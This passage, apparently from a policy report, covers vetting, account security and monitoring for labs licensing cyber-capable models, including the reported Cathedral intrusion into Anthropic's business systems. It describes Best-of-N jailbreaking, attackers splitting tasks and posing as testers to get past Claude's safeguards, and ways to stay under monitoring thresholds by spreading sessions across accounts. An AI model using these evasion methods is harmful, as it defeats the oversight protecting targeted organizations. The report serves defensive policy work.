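A lab's records about its licensees are also worth stealing, because they show which accounts can get relaxed answers. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into some of the systems where Anthropic keeps business records.

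Cathedral, which was using Anthropic's program for outside security testing, says its AI agents got into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours through other companies' software used for sales, personnel and administration. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

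Anthropic agrees that Cathedral got in but describes a smaller incident. It says the researchers reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not the model weights, source code, or customers' conversations with Claude. The systems contained business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation.

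The two companies also give different impressions of how hard the job was. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. Both accounts can be true if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours after those attempts.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." The company says it shut off the access the same day and has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. It isn't clear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or of Cathedral's report. Either way, the agents had already read internal records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

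Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the testing program's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Each company benefits commercially from its own version. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so a dramatic finding is good advertising. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data.

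Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that connecting outside applications to a company's systems is a risk everywhere and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the exposed records included anyone in Anthropic's access program. A thief could use a contact list to choose phishing targets, though not to gain access to a relaxed model. Losing the application files would be worse, since they may include identity documents and details of red teams' work. The Mythos group and Cathedral both got in through suppliers, so a lab should keep those files out of ordinary sales software and limit which contractors can open them.

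### Would the public hear about a misused account?

The number of published cases is a poor measure of how often approved users misuse or resell their AI access. The public learned about the Mythos group because somebody talked to a reporter, and about Williams and the ransomware negotiators because prosecutors brought charges. Reporters and prosecutors may never hear about an employee who quietly passes a few exploits to a friend.

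The programs are also too new for criminal cases to have revealed much. Martino's crimes began in April 2023, and the court sentenced him 39 months later. If a licensee had started selling access when OpenAI launched its pilot in February 2026, a case that took equally long would reach sentencing in May 2029. Charges would become public earlier, but quite possibly not within the first year.

Outside researchers will also find it harder to spot misuse of a hosted model than misuse of a copied tool. Elastic could connect the malicious samples it examined to one copy of Shellter Elite because they all carried the same expiry time. An exploit that a model writes may contain nothing that identifies the account that requested it. The lab may be the only organization with records linking the exploit to the account, and it then has to decide whether to publish an embarrassing result.

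Labs sometimes disclose misuse of their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack roughly 30 organizations, as Chowdhary notes. The report predates Project Glasswing and OpenAI's pilot, so it doesn't show how either company would handle misuse by a customer it had vetted.

A lack of public cases would be better evidence that access isn't being openly resold than that it isn't being privately misused. A criminal who sells access to strangers has to advertise, and security companies watch the forums where this happens, but an employee who uses an approved account for one attack doesn't have to tell anyone. Labs could make the public record more informative by regularly publishing how many accounts they investigated, how many they closed for misuse, and how long each case took to discover.

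| Case | Route | Safeguard that failed | Time to discovery | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's access and a guess about the model's location | Control over a supplier's access | Two weeks until the press report | Unapproved use; reportedly no cyberattacks |
| Peter Williams, from 2022 | A general manager sold his employer's exploits | Trust in senior staff | Unclear; the thefts lasted three years | Eight components sold to a Russian broker; $35 million loss |
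| Attacks by Goldberg, Martin and Martino, 2023 | Security staff became attackers | Employers' checks on staff | Unclear; the attacks lasted about seven months | Five companies attacked; one paid about $1.27 million |
| Martino's clients, from 2023 | A negotiator sold confidential information | Duty of confidentiality to clients | Unclear | A gang used the information to extort five clients |
| MAPP, 2025 | A member may have misused early warnings | Confidentiality agreement, if there was a leak | First known attacks came 13 days after the first notice | Up to 400 organizations targeted; no proven link to a leak |
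| Cathedral, 2026 | Flaws in suppliers' software | Security of connected business software | Unclear; Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some activity before Cathedral reported it | Researchers reached internal messages, pay details and some customer records |

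## How should applicants be vetted?

An applicant can be who it claims to be and still be a bad licensee. Peter Williams did not fake his identity and had years of relevant experience, but he sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. A lab needs to answer four questions about each applicant, because good evidence on one does little to answer the others.

| Question | Useful evidence | What can still go wrong |
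|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant who it claims to be? | Photo ID, live selfie, business registration, company email domain | A criminal registers a real company or pays one to apply |
| Does it do this kind of work? | Testing accreditation, staff certifications, credits for reported flaws, test reports | A skilled criminal can earn some of these |
| Can it protect its access? | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials, managed devices | An authorized user misuses the access on purpose |
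| Could someone compel or induce it to pass the access on? | Ownership, main customers, legal duties to report flaws, background checks | Bribes and private threats leave no paperwork |

### Checking identity

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, phone-based IDs and employee badges don't count. Someone applying on behalf of an organization shows the same ID and gives the organization's legal name, address and registration number.

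Vetting can be quick for an honest individual. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German IT blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes running into a cyber block during a coding session in September and completing the application the same day. The program still had a single level of access at the time.

Persona stores the ID and the selfie, although Anthropic's staff can view them when needed, for example to handle an appeal. An intruder who reached Anthropic's own business systems, as Cathedral did in October, shouldn't find those images there. But Persona handles applicants to both companies, which makes it an attractive target.

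OpenAI requires individuals to pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, the kind banks use on new clients, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For organizations, the owner of the company's account must first submit an application, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Persona may then email the company's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI then does its own checks of eligibility and suitability.

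Identity checks can also fail because of a fault in the lab's own systems. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. A lab should record which checks each account passed, so that it can repeat a faulty check without making honest users redo the whole application.

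### Evidence of real security work

For Defense Access, its lowest tier, Anthropic asks applicants only to describe their security work. Red Team Access, which covers building exploits and breaking into systems with permission, requires proof. Anthropic has different lists for different applicants:

- A testing firm needs one item in its own name: a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalog (the public list of known software flaws), the authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership in FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, or a testing accreditation such as CREST.
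- A smaller testing firm with none of those needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past year.
- A company's own red team needs evidence of the company's security program, such as the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, an ISO 27001 certificate, an outside auditor's SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to name the team's lead, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the testers' skill through certifications, public work or a redacted report.
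- A government red team needs the same details about its people and its tests, but not the evidence of a security program.

A testing firm needs only one item on its list, so the list is about as strong as its easiest item. An accredited firm has been examined by the accrediting body, but a CVE credit shows only that someone at the firm found and reported a flaw. A criminal group that writes its own exploits could probably earn a CVE credit within months.

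AI is also making flaws easier to find. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system's kernel, all of which could give an intruder higher privileges. As a result, a single CVE credit will probably become weaker evidence of a team's own skill, and it doesn't show that the team is honest. A lab could ask for a longer history of credits, or accept a recent credit only with a client reference.

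Anthropic prefers evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they are authorized to test critical systems.

OpenAI is less specific about its criteria. It lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An applicant can't easily tell from this list what to prepare, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same firm.

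### Protecting the account

Someone who steals an approved account bypasses these checks, so both companies also set login rules. Anthropic's rules get stricter with each tier.

| Tier | Security controls the applicant must attest to |
|---|---|
| Defense Access, until December 15, 2026 | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Defense Access, from December 15 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; no static or long-lived API keys |
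| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; weekly replacement of API keys; accounts on the company's own domain; devices that the organization controls; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks on users |
| Specialized Access | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Multi-factor authentication means logging in with something besides a password. If the second factor is a code sent by text message, an attacker can trick the user into typing it into a fake login page. A phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only on the genuine site.

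An API key is a string of characters that a program uses to log in. Anybody who copies one can use it, and programmers often leave keys in their code by accident. If a key is replaced every seven days, a stolen one works for a week at most. Instead of API keys, Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a credential that soon expires.

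Anthropic's article is inconsistent about API keys in the higher tiers. Its checklist for Red Team and Specialized Access allows keys if the applicant replaces them weekly, but its setup instructions for the developer platform require applicants in both tiers to turn them off. Applicants should plan for the stricter rule.

OpenAI is stricter with individuals. Before they can start the identity check, they must have a paid plan and set up two secure sign-in methods and at least one physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as a physical key. OpenAI also turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery for these accounts. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

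OpenAI introduced these requirements in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) required individuals using the company's most permissive models to have secure sign-in by June 1. In August, the company announced that hardware keys would be compulsory from September 1, though its help pages now give existing users until October 1. In April, OpenAI let organizations attest to phishing-resistant login instead. Organizations in Daybreak Red must now enforce single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

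### Is self-attestation good enough?

Much of this security evidence is self-attestation, meaning the applicant states that it has the controls in place. A careless firm can make that statement without checking, and a criminal can lie.

A lab can replace some of an applicant's promises with technical checks. When an individual registers a security key with OpenAI, the key sends signed information about the key's model, which OpenAI verifies. This is also called attestation, but the evidence comes from the device. Anthropic's developer platform does not activate relaxed access in a workspace until the workspace's settings meet the tier's requirements.

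Anthropic can't observe other controls directly. For example, it can't tell from a login whether the licensee ran a background check on the user, or whether the user's laptop has other software on it. To check these controls, a lab could ask a sample of licensees for proof each year and require outside audits of those in the top tier. The written promise is still useful because, if it turns out to be false, the lab has a clear reason to withdraw access even if it can't prove that anybody misused the model.

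### Pressure to pass the access on

The risk of compelled or induced diversion depends on who has power over the applicant. Even if a company has a perfect security record, a government can order it to hand over the flaws it finds, an owner can demand the results, and a large customer can threaten to leave.

Anthropic's October rules addressed the problem directly. Anthropic gave five factors that might count against an organization:

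- The main business falls outside defense.
- Anthropic can't confirm who the organization is or what it does.
- The legal and regulatory environment creates a risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel access to them.
- The organization mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which makes it more likely that the capabilities will be passed on or repurposed.
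- The organization applied for a tier with requirements it doesn't meet.

Anthropic said it would be more cautious about firms that supply the military, intelligence agencies or police, but it didn't rule them out. The current version of the article no longer lists these reasons, though Anthropic may still apply them. A security firm whose main client is a police force could now prepare a full Red Team application without learning that having that client might count against it.

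The current checklist doesn't mention owners, main customers or legal duties to report flaws. A lab should ask about all three and trace ownership up to the ultimate parent company. A firm in a country that requires companies to report flaws can answer truthfully and still be too risky for a tier that covers finding unknown flaws, though it may be suitable for one limited to analyzing malware.

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company is tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. If a request fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy makes sense, because a dishonest applicant who learned which detail failed could change it. But a lab could safely tell applicants which of the four questions they failed on, and honest firms need to know this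 to decide whether to send better documents or give up.

### Decision times

In October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand is causing longer waits for Red Team Access. Specialized Access has no target, and its joint review with the US government makes it slower than Red Team Access. OpenAI gives no target for either of its tiers.

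A two-day review is fast for a company planning ahead but slow for one under attack, so security teams should apply before they need access. During the review, Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they already qualify for. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### What vetting can and can't achieve

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 1% of them are malicious. If vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, it admits 10 malicious applicants and turns away 495 honest ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

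| | Honest | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 9,405 | 10 | 9,415 |
| Turned away | 495 | 90 | 585 |

Vetting reduces the malicious share from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 940 licensees. It also turns away 495 honest applicants, who make up 85% of all rejections. If labs share information about applicants, they therefore shouldn't treat a rejection as good evidence that somebody is a criminal.

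Now suppose the lab gets stricter and rejects 99% of malicious applicants, but also 20% of honest ones. It admits 1 malicious applicant instead of 10 and turns away 1,980 honest ones instead of 495. That is 165 more honest applicants turned away for each additional malicious one stopped. This tradeoff could be reasonable for a model that will attack a power grid's controls, but it is hard to justify for one that helps analyze malware. This is a good reason to set different standards for different tiers.

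Letting people reapply also changes the numbers. If everyone turned away in the original example tries once more and faces the same odds, about 470 of the 495 honest applicants get in, along with 9 of the 90 malicious ones. This corrects most of the wrongful rejections but nearly doubles the number of malicious licensees, from 10 to 19. A lab can do better by linking repeat applications through the ID or registration number and looking closely at any story that has changed.

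The calculation so far treats each applicant as entirely honest or entirely malicious, but Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users in one organization. If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to misuse the access, the chance that a team of 75 includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7.2%.

If all 9,405 honest applicants were teams of 75, about 680 of them would contain a bad insider, compared with 10 malicious applicants who got through vetting. Most real teams are smaller, but even if each had five people, about 47 would contain a bad insider. With teams of 75, the number containing a bad insider would fall below 10 only if fewer than about 1 person in 70,000 were bad.

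Nobody knows the true rate of bad insiders, and one acting alone may do less harm than a whole criminal organization, since colleagues might notice. Still, stricter vetting of organizations does little about insiders. Background checks help screen out people who already have a record. Lowering the cap to 25 users, the limit for Specialized Access, also reduces the chance of a bad insider to about 2.5%.

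### FIN7's sham security firms

Criminals have set up fake security companies before. FIN7, a hacking group of more than 70 people, stole payment card data, mostly from American restaurants, casinos and hotels, and caused more than $1 billion in losses. It recruited some of its staff through Combi Security, a front company that claimed to be based in Russia and Israel and advertised penetration testing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Level Organizer of Notorious Hacking Group Sentenced to Prison* describes a company with "a phony website and no legitimate customers". The clients listed on the website included several of FIN7's American victims, according to *Three members of notorious FIN7 criminal ring in custody* (2018).

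After US prosecutors exposed Combi, FIN7 created another front company, Bastion Secure. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* explains how investigators found that it was fake. FIN7 had copied most of the website from a real security company and left that company's phone number in the code. The name resembled those of several real businesses, so a quick search would bring up reassuring results. But Hong Kong's company register had no entry for Bastion Secure, and the managers of its supposed Moscow office building said it had no office there.

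A lab that checked registration numbers could have caught Bastion Secure. Calling one of Combi's supposed clients would have exposed Combi too, as long as the lab found the client's phone number itself.

But FIN7 built these companies to fool job seekers, and it could have made them more convincing if it had wanted to fool a lab. Registering a real company and waiting a year isn't difficult. FIN7 also hired IT specialists who thought they had an ordinary job, and such people can supply genuine IDs and perhaps certifications. Bastion Secure offered salaries of $800 to $1,200 a month. At the higher salary, the two testers that Anthropic requires from a small firm would cost $28,800 a year, less than half of what Conti spent to get a Cobalt Strike license, though certified testers might well cost more.

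A satisfied client is the hardest thing for a front company to fake. Anthropic accepts a redacted test report in place of a client reference, but the redactions may hide the name of the only outsider who could confirm the report. A lab should ask small firms for at least one client it can contact in confidence. This check still wouldn't catch a real company with real clients that secretly works for a gang, as the company that bought Conti's license did.

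### Does the paperwork favor large firms?

Large organizations have an easier time getting access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying is easier for a company with a government-affairs team. Formal applications are fairer, but a small company may have to spend months getting the ISO 27001 certificate that a big bank already has.

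Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters can get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue without any company paperwork. Small testing firms can submit evidence from Anthropic's alternative list. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidized access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organizations, but the subsidy doesn't guarantee approval.

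The allowances leave gaps at the higher tiers. A one-person testing business can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, so it needs an accreditation, a CVE credit or another item on the main list. The alternative list also covers only testing firms, so it doesn't help a small company with its own red team, which may have no annual report with a cybersecurity section, certificate, audit report or year-old bug bounty. Anthropic lets critical infrastructure operators rely on a security obligation in their sector instead, but it lists no such substitute for other companies. Those companies could hire a testing firm that is approved to serve clients. At OpenAI, a company interested in Daybreak Red has to contact its account representative, which a small firm may not have.

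A lab could close some of these gaps without lowering its standards. A solo tester could provide two client references instead of a second certified colleague, and a small company could let the lab verify its login and device settings directly instead of buying an audit. Both alternatives would take more of the reviewers' time, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already running late.

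## How should use be monitored?

A lab that hosts a model can monitor how licensees use it, but doing this well is difficult. Malicious sessions are rare, so most alarms are false, and a defender's logs contain secrets that the defender may have promised to protect.

### From a logged request to a decision

Under Anthropic's default rules, a classifier immediately screens each request to one of its strongest models and can block it. Anthropic then stores the prompt and answer for at least 30 days, and automated systems search them for signs of harm. When these systems flag something, a person can review it and decide whether it is a false alarm, a reason to question the customer, or misuse that justifies restricting the account.

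Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that its staff can't read stored conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after it is flagged, and each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

Human reviewers can't look at everything the filters stop. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's safeguards redirected requests in under 5% of sessions, which could still mean tens of thousands of interventions per million sessions. The lab has to choose which cases people should review, and the reviewers need security training to judge them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a safeguards team that includes specialists in enforcement, data science and threat intelligence.

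Reviewers also need the time and authority to act on what they find, which DEA staff often lacked during the opioid crisis.

### What a single prompt hides

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of success, 300 versions have a 95% chance of at least one success. Each failure looks like an ordinary blocked request, but 300 nearly identical ones from the same account are hard to mistake for routine work.

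Attackers can also carry material from one session to the next. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that discarded each session when it ended could easily have missed the connection between them.

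Comparing sessions also helps a lab notice when a thief is using an honest licensee's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are difficult to detect without a way to spot abnormal behavior. A login at an odd hour is weak evidence of theft, but if a malware analyst's account suddenly starts attacking banks, someone should review it quickly.

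### The hackers who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and spent the next ten days working out how far it went. The activity was part of a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly 30 organizations, which Anthropic made public that November. Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-1002 and says they broke into a small number of their targets. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

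Hackers who used Claude in an attack split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were doing defensive tests. An honest tester would say the same, so a lab should check a stated purpose against the account's behavior.

The ten-day investigation doesn't show how long the hackers had access or how quickly Anthropic's monitoring works, because Anthropic gave the date it noticed them but not the date they started. They had already broken into some of their targets by the time Anthropic stopped them.

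One sign of the attack was its pace. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human could match. Such speed would be weaker evidence of an attack today, because honest security teams also run AI agents at high speed.

Monitoring licensees is harder than monitoring the general public. A lab has good reason to close an ordinary customer's account if that customer spends a week breaking into networks, but it may have approved a licensee with Red Team Access to do the same thing.

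### Eight real alarms among a thousand false ones

Suppose licensees run a million sessions and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 80% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and a real detector could be better or worse.

The detector flags 8 of the 10 malicious sessions. It also flags about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1 in 126 flagged sessions is malicious. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take one full-time reviewer more than six weeks. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag too quickly.

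The lab would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 125, to 0.0008%, for half the flags to be real. Grouping the flags by account is probably easier.

Suppose the sessions come from 10,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, and two of those accounts each ran five malicious sessions. The lab reviews only accounts with three or more flags. If false alarms fall at random, one or two honest accounts will reach three flags, and each malicious account has a 94% chance of doing so. Reviewers then have three or four accounts to examine, about half of them malicious.

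False alarms cluster among testing firms, though, because these firms routinely build exploits. If 50 honest firms trigger ten false alarms each, half the total, all 50 reach the threshold and the lab has about 52 accounts to review.

The lab can then compare the flagged work with each account's approved purpose. Suppose 45 of the 50 legitimate firms flagged have Red Team Access, which covers building exploits, and the other five have only Defense Access. Setting aside the 45 leaves about seven accounts, including the two malicious ones. But if the attackers also have Red Team Access and their work resembles ordinary testing, the lab will set them aside too.

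| Method | Cases to review | Malicious cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Review every flagged session | About 1,008 sessions | 8 |
| Review accounts with three or more flags, if false alarms are random | 3 or 4 accounts | Usually 2 |
| The same, if testing firms cause half the false alarms | About 52 accounts | Usually 2 |
| The same, setting aside accounts whose flagged work fits their tier | About 7 accounts, or 5 if the attackers' work fits their tier | Usually 2, or none if it fits |

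When an account's use matches its approved purpose, the lab should lower its priority for review but keep the case open. The lab should also review a random sample of these lower-priority accounts, because otherwise an attacker with the right access tier could avoid scrutiny indefinitely.

An attacker can also stay under the threshold by running one malicious session from each of ten accounts. To detect this, the lab has to link the accounts, for example through a shared payment method or registered owner. Vetting makes this tactic harder because opening ten approved accounts takes much more work than opening ten ordinary ones.

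### What a defender's logs give away

Logs of a penetration tester's sessions can include a map of the client's network, working passwords, and exploits for unpatched flaws. Anyone who stole the logs could use them to attack the client, and the Cathedral intrusion shows that labs can't assume their own records are safe.

Many licensees also have legal duties to protect this information. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so their own cleared staff had to review them. Some would also have to notify all their customers and update contracts before letting another company store the data.

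The conflict sharpened on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models. Forrester pointed out that this overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. It also linked the stored data to "potential government visibility", because a White House order had set up a voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government before release. That link is weak, since the order, as Forrester describes it, covers models and not customers' prompts. But a court could still compel a lab to hand over logs it has kept.

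### Who holds the data

Anthropic has since added alternatives. The main arrangements for businesses using its strongest models are:

| Arrangement | Who keeps prompts and answers | What the monitoring can compare | Who reviews flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Many sessions | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Zero data retention, by exemption | Nobody on Anthropic's side, unless its systems flag the session | Mainly one request at a time | Anthropic, if it keeps the flagged session |
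| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud storage | Many sessions | The customer's own staff |

Required retention gives the lab the most evidence, but 30 days may be too short to trace an exploit that turns up later. If a leak went unnoticed for nine weeks, as Shellter Elite's did, a lab would already have deleted the earliest sessions unless it had flagged them. The lab could keep a less detailed record for longer, such as the account, date and type of work, without keeping the client's secrets.

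Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention, according to its *API and data retention*. A penetration tester's flagged sessions are likely to be the ones that contain working exploits, so the data Anthropic may keep includes some of the most sensitive material.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to detect patterns without holding the data. Anthropic announced it in September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, which the customer can encrypt with its own keys. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of that traffic. If they find something suspicious, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then reads the matching transcripts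 and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). The alerts can also reveal when an honest customer's agent has exceeded its limits.

EFS keeps client secrets away from Anthropic's staff, but the customer has to do more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs that the alert queue is "now yours to staff". The customer also pays for the storage and loses some features. For instance, Anthropic's interface for large batches of requests rejects new jobs under EFS zero retention, which could inconvenience a team that scans a lot of code.

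The greater weakness for licensing is that the licensee investigates itself. This works well when the suspect is a thief with a stolen password or a junior employee, because the company wants to catch them, but badly when the company is a front for criminals or the suspect is in charge, as Peter Williams was at Trenchant. A flag about a manager shouldn't go only to people who report to that manager.

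Anthropic could reduce this risk without reading every transcript. It could require each licensee to send alerts to someone outside the approved team, such as an internal auditor, and to respond to serious ones by a deadline. For the highest tiers, an independent reviewer with suitable clearance could examine the transcripts inside the customer's storage.

Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are already separate options in EFS, so a customer could in principle keep the data in its own storage and still let a person at Anthropic review flagged sessions.

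### Which licensees can keep zero retention?

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program by default. But an organization that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the program with zero retention, as long as the use is internal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the exemption for Fable as a temporary step toward EFS. Anthropic or its cloud partner contacts organizations that qualify, and others can ask.

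Real-time classifiers still check exempt licensees' traffic, the usage policy still applies, and Anthropic can still take enforcement action or withdraw the exemption. Anthropic mostly loses the chance to compare stored sessions. It would probably catch a licensee that asked for ransomware outright, but it could miss one that spread an attack over 50 ordinary-looking requests.

Because the exemption covers only internal use, a bank testing its own systems can qualify, but a penetration-testing firm can't use it for client work, even though the firm's logs contain other people's secrets. The firm should therefore tell its clients about the data retention before the test starts. Individual researchers have even less choice, because Anthropic's consumer plans already retain prompts and answers.

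Staff also need to know which model they are using. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, written for Anthropic's earlier single-tier program, explains that the coding tool turned off zero retention only for requests to cyber-verified models. The user's normal privacy settings still applied to requests to other models in the same conversation. Since a model usually receives the earlier conversation with each new message, a user who switched to a cyber-verified model partway through could have exposed earlier, supposedly private text to retention.

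Access through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, is limited for a related reason. Anthropic's program requires human review of automated flags by default, which Bedrock doesn't support yet, so only organizations with a retention exemption can currently use the program there. This follows the rules, but it means Anthropic can't routinely compare the stored sessions of any licensee on Bedrock.

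EFS should fix this, because the customer's staff do the reviewing. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the services in the November beta, with Amazon operating the safeguards. Anthropic's help article on the program still describes EFS as something to wait for, so Bedrock customers should ask whether joining the beta makes them eligible to apply.

On Google's Agent Platform, by contrast, a licensee has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses.

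### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI has kept offering zero data retention to eligible business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The two companies' positions have since moved closer, because both now want to compare sessions without giving their own staff access to the text.

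OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's Private Safety Processing system, in which automated software looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system is for enterprise and API customers, so it doesn't help an individual researcher on a consumer plan.

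When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it to support an appeal or an investigation.

The label on a severe cyber alert is very little evidence for judging a security team, because OpenAI can't tell from it whether the alert came from an authorized test of a bank or from a theft. If OpenAI acts on the alert alone, it will sometimes cut off honest testers, but if it waits for the customer to share more, a dishonest customer can refuse. OpenAI should make the license conditional on customers explaining repeated severe alerts.

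Customers approved for Daybreak who want zero retention must arrange it separately. OpenAI says a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must have Private Safety Processing set up. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which lets exempt licensees use relaxed models without keeping any sessions to compare. OpenAI's rule is better for models this capable because it protects clients' secrets and still allows some detection of long campaigns.

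### What labs should publish

Outsiders can't tell from a policy document whether a lab's monitoring works. At least twice a year, each lab should publish the following for every tier:

- The number of licensees, and how many use each data-retention arrangement.
- The number of flags, and how many of them a person reviewed.
- The number of confirmed cases of misuse, and whether the lab's own monitoring, the licensee or an outsider found each one.
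- The typical time from the first suspicious session to review, and from review to action.
- The number of alerts that customers never answered.

The figures are useful only together. The lab in the example above would seem to have a serious crime problem if it reported only its 1,008 flags, and a small one if it reported only its 8 confirmed cases. A lab that never reviewed its flags might report no misuse. The source of each discovery matters because if the police found a case first, the monitoring missed it or caught it too late. For a very small tier, a lab could publish ranges to avoid identifying a customer.

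Anthropic publishes case studies, such as its reports on GTG-1002 and the operation against 50 organizations, and an overview of its safety processes, last updated on July 23, 2026. Case studies help defenders recognize an attack, but the lab chooses which ones to publish, and they don't show how many similar cases it missed. The two companies' current help articles on their access programs describe the rules but give no counts of flags, reviews or confirmed misuse among licensees. A company-wide total of closed accounts wouldn't provide those counts, because it would mix the few vetted security teams with large numbers of spammers and fraudsters.

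Systems like EFS will make some of these numbers harder to collect, because the customer's staff decide whether an alert was real. Where Anthropic runs the safeguards itself, it should still be able to count the alerts its software created and the answers it received.

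## How can a lab check that the work is authorized and stays with the licensee?

An end-use check has to establish that the target's owner consented to the test and who received the result. A lab usually can't establish either from its logs. Even a tester with a signed contract may sell the exploit afterwards.

### What the lab can see and what it takes on trust

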